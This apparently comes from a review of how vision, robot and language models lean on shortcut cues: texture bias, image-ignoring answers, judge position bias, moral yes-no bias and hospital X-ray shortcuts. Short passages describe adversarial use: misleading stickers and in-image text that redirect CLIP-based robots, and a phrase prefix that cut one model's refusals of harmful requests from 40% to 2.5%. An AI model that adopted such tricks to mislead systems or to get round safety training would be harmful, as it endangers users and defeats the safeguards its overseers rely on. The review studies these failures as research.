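Kim, Lee and colleagues made a further critique in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026). They showed the 2018 images to people, who often disagreed about which texture they were looking at. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also pointed out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, though the second model uses both cues far more.

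Their last criticism is that the result depends on which labels the tester allows. When networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, their top answer matched the shape on 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Going by those averages, restricting the list alone lowers texture's share of the matching answers from 84% to 60%.

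Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images, each showing either a pure shape or a pure texture. They scored a model by how high it ranked the right label (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) and compared its average scores on the two kinds of image. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones.

This result seems to give Burgert and colleagues only limited support, because the cues in the new test no longer compete and the researchers picked categories that are easy to recognise by one cue or the other. A different choice could have changed how much models appeared to rely on each cue. The researchers validated the test partly by checking that certain training methods had the expected effects, which is not very convincing because the effects of training are part of the dispute.

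Experiments have contradicted the claim that CNNs are texture-biased by nature. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves already raised the share of ResNet-50's decisions that matched shape from 22% to 81% by changing its training pictures. Still, a ResNet-50 with standard training handles these images very differently from people. Whether its preferred cue is "texture" or "local shape" depends partly on definition, because the 2018 experiment counted a pattern of many small bottles as bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. The 2018 and 2025 results are both consistent with a network that relies on small details and makes little use of how they are arranged. A cue preference belongs to a particular trained model on a particular set of images, so a tester who wants to rely on one should measure it in more than one way.

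### When a picture disagrees with a text or with memory

Vision-language models take pictures and text together and answer in words. Text is one more cue for them, and so is what they learned about the world in training. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six such models a picture of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence stating where the marker was. The two disagreed slightly, so each answer showed how far the model trusted the picture:

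answer = w · (position in picture) + (1 − w) · (position in text)

The best weight depends on how reliable each source is. If the model's typical error is σₚ from the picture alone and σₜ from the text alone, and the errors follow a normal distribution, then

w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₜ²)

For example, if the picture has an error of 0.05 and the sentence has an error of 0.10, the picture should get a weight of 0.8. In six steps each, the researchers blurred the marker and widened the interval in the sentence. All six models shifted their weight in the right direction, but only by 23% to 99% of the ideal amount, or 11% to 82% under a stricter version of the ideal.

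The models' strategy was also often cruder than the averages suggest. Between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. A model with an average weight of 0.3 on the picture had often copied the text for most answers and read the picture for the rest, without blending the two.

Models don't always favour text over other cues. Xie and Alanwar also recoloured objects in photographs, such as turning a banana purple, and the models named the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered that by 4 to 9 percentage points.

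When vision language models count the parts of a familiar thing, they often answer from memory rather than from the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on familiar things with a small change, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a dog with a fifth leg. The models were right on every unaltered picture but on only 17.05% of the counting questions about altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers gave the usual number. Masking out the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

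*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and 554 pairs of pictures. Average accuracy across 16 models was 91.6% when the count was the usual one and 49.5% when it was not. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each result is a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. The models gave exactly the usual count in 77% of their errors, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors over many numbers. The models were wrong more often when parts were missing than when there were extra parts.

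Recognising the object in the picture seems to trigger the memory. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted improved accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also improved accuracy. The main results are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four of them added only 3.8 points.

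A model can also fail to use visual information that it has encoded. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models for the slant of a dotted surface. The models mostly gave a few stock answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture showed. Yet a simple linear readout could recover the geometry from the vision part of the four models they examined. In those models, at least, much of the loss happens after the vision part has processed the image.

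*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six standard image tests with the images removed, without telling the models that anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described the absent image in detail. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray test, beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same test. However, these figures include lucky guesses. On four-choice questions, a model that scores 60% with images would still score 25% by guessing at random, which is 42% of its original accuracy.

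Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, do make that correction in their work on questions that come with several images. They turn all the images but one grey and compute

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

A ρ near 1 means that a model does about as well with one image as with all of them. Of 32,688 questions from 19 public tests, 24.2% needed at most one image, and on a sample of these the median ρ over 23 models was 0.78. On questions that needed several images, the median was 0.18, but the models still sometimes answered from a single image. In three models that the researchers examined closely, 75% to 85% of wrong answers matched an answer the model gave when it saw only one image, while a wrong option picked at random would match about half the time. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that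 a model compares images.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, but they often ignore the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three models in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of their training data.

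The training set had over a million episodes, but it was a patchwork of smaller collections, each with its own camera positions and its own few tasks. The view alone could therefore tell a model which collection it was in and roughly what to do. For two collections that share no views and no tasks, Xing and colleagues measure the link between view and task as

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the views and the tasks within each collection. With one view and one task in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the view gives the task away completely. With eight equally common views and eight equally common tasks in each, C is 12 and the link drops to 0.25. Variety only dilutes the shortcut, though, since any view still reveals which collection it came from. Removing that clue requires collections that overlap, for example the same tasks filmed from the same positions.

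Xie and Alanwar ran a conflict test on robots by swapping the instruction but leaving the scene unchanged. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, the model OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had always predicted the task, it did so about 0% of the time and continued to do the old task. In these same scenes, a second model, π0.5, carried out the new instruction 28% of the time, did the old task 30% of the time and completed neither 42% of the time.

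A robot model can keep following instructions even when the picture alone identifies the task. The researchers tried to make a model ignore its instructions by painting a coloured square, one colour per task, into every training picture and fine-tuning the model on the result. The model ignored the square and still followed 92% of swapped instructions, against 93% without squares. As in the experiments on simplicity bias, the model used one cue and ignored another, but here it used the instruction because it had already learned to do so in its earlier training.

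Irrelevant objects can also make a robot fail at its task. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, added three to five such objects to simulated tabletops, and the robotic model π0.5's success rate on a stacking task fell from 94% to 61%. When they trained the model to direct its attention to the robot and the relevant objects, its success rate on the cluttered tables rose to 88%. Its attention also matched the relevant regions far better, but the training directly rewarded that match, so the success rate is better evidence that the training helped.

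### What an attacker gains

Someone who knows which cue a model prefers knows what to change to fool it, without access to the model's internals or a long search. Printed words are the clearest example. *QuISE* (2026) begins its history of such attacks with Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that a misleading label could make CLIP classify an object as what the label said. Later attackers have also used text in images to give models new instructions.

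Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, cite a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. They then tried this kind of attack on a simulated household robot, using stickers that named the object it was trying to fetch. The attacker needs only brief access to the room and a rough idea of what the robot usually fetches. The attack worked in 40 of 59 trials, and in some of them the robot delivered the wrong object. Because the robot stored the false label in its map of the room, the error persisted after the sticker was out of view.

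The 59 trials came from a pool of 1,199, most of which were unusable because the robot seldom completed its task even without an attack. The researchers had also modified the robot so that CLIP could overrule its original object detector, which does not respond to written words and so would have been immune to this sticker. The result applies to robots that let a model like CLIP decide what an object is.

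## Experiments on language models that judge and decide

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and researchers are testing them for screening job applicants and sorting patients by urgency. Errors in these tasks are hard to count because often nobody knows the right verdict. A counterfactual test can reveal errors without a known right verdict, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right. The tester changes one thing that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, keeps the rest fixed, and counts how often the verdict changes.

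### One comparison in both orders

Suppose a model compares answers X and Y to each of 100 questions, once with X first and once with Y first.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Questions |
|---|---|
| X both times | 50 |
| Y both times | 20 |
| Whichever answer came first | 25 |
| Whichever answer came second | 5 |

X wins 75 of 100 comparisons when it comes first and 55 of 100 when it comes second. The average, 65%, is the model's preference for X with position balanced out, and the 20-point gap measures the effect of coming first. A tester who used only one order would have reported 75% or 55%.

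Averaging also hides how often X wins when position doesn't decide the result. Each of the 30 questions decided by position gives one win to X and one to Y, which pulls the average towards 50%. On the other 70 questions, X wins 71% of the time.

Two common scores for position bias can give different results. The first is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the two answers swap places. Here it is 30%. The other is how far the model's rate of picking the first answer is from 50%. The model picks the first answer in 120 of 200 comparisons, or 60%, so this score is 10 points. If the model had picked the first answer in both orders on 15 questions and the second answer in both orders on another 15, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the other score would be zero.

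Some verdicts would change even if the tester sent the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract these:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by repetition

If repetition alone changed 4% of verdicts, the excess in the example would be 26%.

### Position and length

Measured flip rates vary widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates of 24% to 53% for four models choosing between two summaries. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models comparing answers that contained advertising were inconsistent 31% of the time on average. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs.

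The newest large models do far better on at least one test. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The models hardly ever changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The choice of pairs probably explains part of the difference from the results on summaries, since position matters most when two answers are close in quality. The models that judged the summaries also included older ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.1.

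The order of the options still biases smaller models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 models' choices were from an even split between the first and second options. The distance was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The direction of the bias also varies between models, so no single correction would suit them all. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one.

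Length bias is harder to test because a longer answer may really be better, so a correlation between length and verdict is weak evidence of bias. Testers therefore pad an answer without adding content. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another, since a model might reward padding as thorough or penalise it as long-winded. Earlier studies they cite found that models favoured long answers more than people did. However, in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models scored one answer at a time, and the strongest models generally gave lower scores to answers with biasing material than to the clean versions.

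### Preference for text written by AI

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The model being tested had to recommend an item. The AI-written descriptions might simply have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them which descriptions were AI-written.

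| Share choosing GPT-4's text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the gap remained for products and papers but disappeared for films. The human baseline comes from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. They could also say they had no preference, so their percentages may not be strictly comparable with the models'.

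Position bias may have hidden part of the models' preference for AI-written text. GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues calculate that if a model picks the first item in 80% of cases, regardless of who wrote it, and the AI-written one in 90% of the rest, the measured preference for AI-written items is only 58%.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models may be responding to style rather than to AI authorship itself. That seems right, and the original experiments did not test whether models recognise AI text. The distinction makes little difference to a seller whose writing loses to a chatbot's, but it matters for how to correct the bias.

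Self-preference is the narrower claim that a model favours its own text over other models' text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data and found that the models shared a preference for AI-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

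### "Yes", "no" and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral advice of language models with people's decisions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 285 people answered 13 moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. A second study with 474 people and reworded dilemmas gave the same result.

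The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version trained as a chatbot but neither in the version without that training. This suggests that chatbot training can cause the biases, though the comparison covered only one family of models.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend can put it down. The first question is whether to ask the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no". A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction twice, although this leaves the deer alive in the first case and lets it be killed in the second.

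Across eight models, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6% to 55%. Flipping a coin for each question would give 25%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the share was 11% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 49% for the version with 8 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest share, but it answered "yes" to both questions 23% of the time, so its advice still depended on the framing.

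Inaction and the word "no" always coincide in this test, and a model drawn to the word would get the same score as one drawn to inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated such effects in ten leading models of 2025 and 2026. He asked whether they approved or opposed a course of action and varied which answer was printed first. Let d be the pull towards "yes" whatever the question, from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Then

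word effect = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

When "yes" was listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a d of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from a preference for the last option.

GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and balanced the letters and their order, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative. It tended to agree both that it approved and that it opposed. Several of the newest models had this hidden bias, so yes-no bias persists in recent models in a different form. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, but on only 20 dilemmas, which limits how far the exact figures generalise.

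### Sentence patterns that override meaning

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models can use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a shortcut. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of its parts of speech. With the usual pattern, the models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly. Substituting antonyms, which broke the meaning but kept the pattern, left accuracy at 90% to 93%. Putting the same facts into the pattern of another kind of fact lowered accuracy to between 40% and 51%.

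In the paper's most striking example, a model still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". But the trained models usually failed on this kind of nonsense, with accuracy of 13% to 24%.

The evidence on existing models is less clear. Researchers replaced some words in short messages with synonyms and had GPT-4o judge the sentiment. Its accuracy was 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't know GPT-4o's training data, so they called a pattern familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. This put the patterns it already handled badly in the unfamiliar group, which explains some of the difference in accuracy.

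The shortcut can also weaken a model's safety training. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put a phrase from a reasoning exercise before each one. They did not test models that reason before answering.

### Fast decision models

Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Most are language models with a new output stage. Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve bias tests on eight of these models, and each model showed bias in three to eight tests. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Several also favoured an answer because most people supposedly preferred it or a famous model had supposedly written it.

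Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Whether a judge should ignore tone entirely is debatable. Both answers in this test were meant to be correct and the better one was only clearer, so a judge could reasonably mark down an angry explanation.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited seven such models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters. Shuffling the options changed 9.8% of answers from the smallest Qwen-based model, Tev1-0.8B, and 2.9% from its larger version. In four other models, it changed at most 1.3%. These results are compatible with the swap results because moving a short label in a list is a milder change than exchanging two long answers.

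Asking two questions in one request changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's true-or-false answers. Adding an irrelevant question, such as whether the text was in English, had almost no effect, so the changes came from the related content, not the extra length.

Delaunay also used HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on matching sentence patterns. For example, "If the train left, the guard waved" contains the words "the train left" but does not imply that the train left. On examples of this type where the implication does not hold, the two models with under a billion parameters were right only 16% to 21% of the time. Every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored 89% or more on the full set. Greater size seems to have stopped models from relying on this shortcut.

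The wording of the question affected accuracy in medical triage. When asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", the larger models answered yes for all of the most urgent group and for 72% to 100% of the next group, for whom the answer key counted yes as wrong. Accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points when Delaunay specified that only life-saving resuscitation qualified. The first question was ambiguous, so it was at least partly responsible for the errors.

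### Different models, same mistakes

Using a second model to check the first works best if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

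Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also make good models appear to share mistakes. Neither point makes a second model a better check on the first, since a plausible wrong option is likely to mislead both.

Suppose a model and its checker are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 40 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 13. If the same questions are hard for both, and they are both wrong on 120 and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the checker approves 72 wrong answers.

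Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts misled both fast decision models and ordinary language models, so fast decision models may not provide an independent check either.

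Shared judgements can also hurt applicants. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of candidates. If the firms ranked candidates at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those candidates may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

### Are the prompts too artificial?

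Critics can reply that the paired yes-or-no format creates the effect, and that nobody asks for moral advice that way. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings on those judgements did not hold up. The choice of cases also affects the measured rate. Lee and colleagues picked scenarios that were likely to reveal omission bias, and the average rate was about 30% on these but 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

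Cheung and colleagues answered the objection by testing everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, and both biases persisted. Laurito and colleagues worded their requests the way a user of an AI assistant might.

Huang removed the answer format and let the models state their decisions in their own words. Two other models recorded which side each had taken, and they agreed on 99.3% of the responses. Models often share mistakes, so this agreement alone is not strong evidence that the records were accurate, but the recorded decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings (median 0.87).

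This result partly supports the critics, because it suggests that much of the yes-no bias comes from forcing a decision into a fixed format. Their objection is weaker for automated grading and screening, where software needs a fixed answer and the "artificial" prompt is the one actually used.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results stops either answer from gaining by its position, but it doubles the number of judgments. A stricter rule accepts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. At the flip rates for summaries, that rule would produce a winner in 47% to 76% of pairs, and the rest would be counted as ties or sent to a human. Neither rule helps with biases from tone, length or AI style, because an answer keeps those features in either position.

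Katoch, Selby and colleagues point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors don't average out over more comparisons. They propose estimating each judge's biases and correcting for them statistically.

Reasoning before answering helps unevenly. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no score 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna's score barely changed, but its hidden bias towards the affirmative answer fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Users may also not get the reasoning they request. On a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1% of calls.

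Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by having models state a moral principle before answering. The bias got worse when models instead gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because they went on to defend their first reply. The moral-principle prompt also increased double "yes" answers, so a tester who counted only double "no" answers would have overestimated the improvement.

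Errors that models share have to be checked against something outside the models. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's verdicts with known correct answers, separately for each model it grades.

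## Tests under changed conditions

The experiments on cues deliberately change one thing. When a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's data, many things change at once, such as the scanners, the patients and the way staff label images. No attacker is involved, and nobody knows beforehand which change will matter, so testers first measure the loss of accuracy and then look for its cause.

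### How testers change the conditions

The easiest method is to damage the pictures in an existing test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, to ImageNet pictures at five strengths. The tester knows exactly what changed, but computer-made fog only imitates real fog.

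Another method is to collect a new test set using the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to do this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set.

The most realistic tests use data from other places or later dates, such as the new camera-trap locations used by Beery and colleagues. Robotaxis undergo a similar but unplanned test when they meet flooded streets or roadworks. A weakness of tests on such data is that the labels and the mix of cases usually change along with the pictures. Accuracy doesn't always fall much. In *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, a model that checks the placement of tubes on X-rays did almost as well on outside data as on its original test.

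### Pneumonia detectors at another hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from the first two sources and kept the Indiana X-rays for outside testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

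A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, because the network's AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone.

The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A program could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given a pneumonia case and another X-ray, it would rank them correctly whenever the pneumonia case was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and the program would get half of those right by chance.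 The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A network could easily learn the rule, because it can detect where an X-ray comes from. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have helped much, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, so even a model built for one hospital could learn this kind of shortcut.

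To test whether the pneumonia detectors used each image's source, the researchers built five training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but a different split of pneumonia cases between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
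| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's source predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the sources it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because differences in how the hospitals labelled pneumonia could explain part of that drop. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 X-rays there showed the disease. Networks trained on just one of the two sources did not do significantly worse on Indiana X-rays than on X-rays from their own source.

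### COVID-19 detectors and their markers

Developers who built COVID-19 detectors in 2020 often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so a detector could use any difference between the collections to classify the images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from NIH's 112,120 X-rays. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia.

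Simpler networks lost as much performance. The original design also lost as much when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes a mismatch in labels an unlikely explanation. Performance dropped by a similar amount when they trained on the Valencia images and tested on the first set, although both classes of Valencia images came from one region.

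The researchers then used heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the left-right markers, arrows, image corners or the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs but also added and removed markers, and the detectors usually classified the redrawn images as the opposite class.

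Direct edits to the images gave the clearest evidence. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray lowered the positive image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised the negative image's log-odds by 13.85. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image multiplied its predicted odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Because these numbers come from single images, they show that markers and positioning can change the output, but they don't show how often markers and positioning determine it.

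A test at an outside hospital can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either may be related to who has COVID-19. Doctors use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for detecting one. Zech and colleagues point out that a detector relying on drains might do well at many hospitals and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

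### Where heat maps mislead

In the COVID-19 work, the researchers used heat maps to form suspicions about a model, then checked them by editing images. Vendors and guidelines suggest a more ambitious use, in which a doctor sees a heat map next to each result and notices when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and applied them to images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, the highest-valued point on the better network's saliency map fell inside the abnormality 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked one point.

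The maps also failed to reveal errors. For each map, the researchers divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. This score should help separate right from wrong findings if bad maps accompany bad answers, but adding it to the model's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC. For one network, it made detection worse in Hanoi. Maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a warning system tuned at NIH applied the score in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

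The score is coarse, because a map can lie inside the chest and still miss the disease or highlight a drain. A radiologist who studied the maps might learn more from them. But Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model's errors, so those who offer the maps as a safeguard should have to show that they work.

### Medical questions without the picture

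Asadi and colleagues removed the images from test questions and found that models often answer from the question alone. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) later examined this in medicine in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

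Some of those extra points came from the order of the answer options and the content of the wrong ones. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images to 32.0%, and replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered it to 20.0%. With images, the same replacement raised the score to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images, mainly because it refused to answer, as a doctor would want.

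When a test removes the image, the accuracy score depends on how the model responds without one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore substituted another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same finding, and change if only one of the two patients has it. Four of the eight systems clearly used the image. They changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the finding differed, and 18% to 26% when it did not. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

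For 452 of the questions, the finding was always present, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% on these, higher than any multimodal system that used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

Written context can outweigh the image too. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), contradictory text overturned between a third and two thirds of correct answers, while an X-ray of the opposite class overturned 2% to 15.5%. Images can even spoil more answers than they correct, though this seems to be rare. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 models on Japanese medical licensing questions with and without their images, and this happened only with Hulu-Med 14B (9.7% spoiled, 8.7% corrected).

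Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a test by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three tests and changed the ranking of models in two. But the cleaned scores are probably too low. The method also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, which leaves only questions that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy test, below the 20% expected from guessing. The method is better for comparing the models involved than for measuring how well any of them interprets images.

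### When the old score predicts the new one

Recht and colleagues found that the best models on the old ImageNet test were generally also the best on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity across many models and datasets. The points lie close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal curve. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the old test gets 78% on the new one, and a model with 95% gets 87%. Every model loses accuracy, but improving the old score still pays off.

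Lotfinia and colleagues found similar agreement between system rankings on two X-ray collections, with a rank correlation of 0.976. The correlation covers only eight systems, and those that ignore the image score about 50% on both collections whatever the X-rays show.

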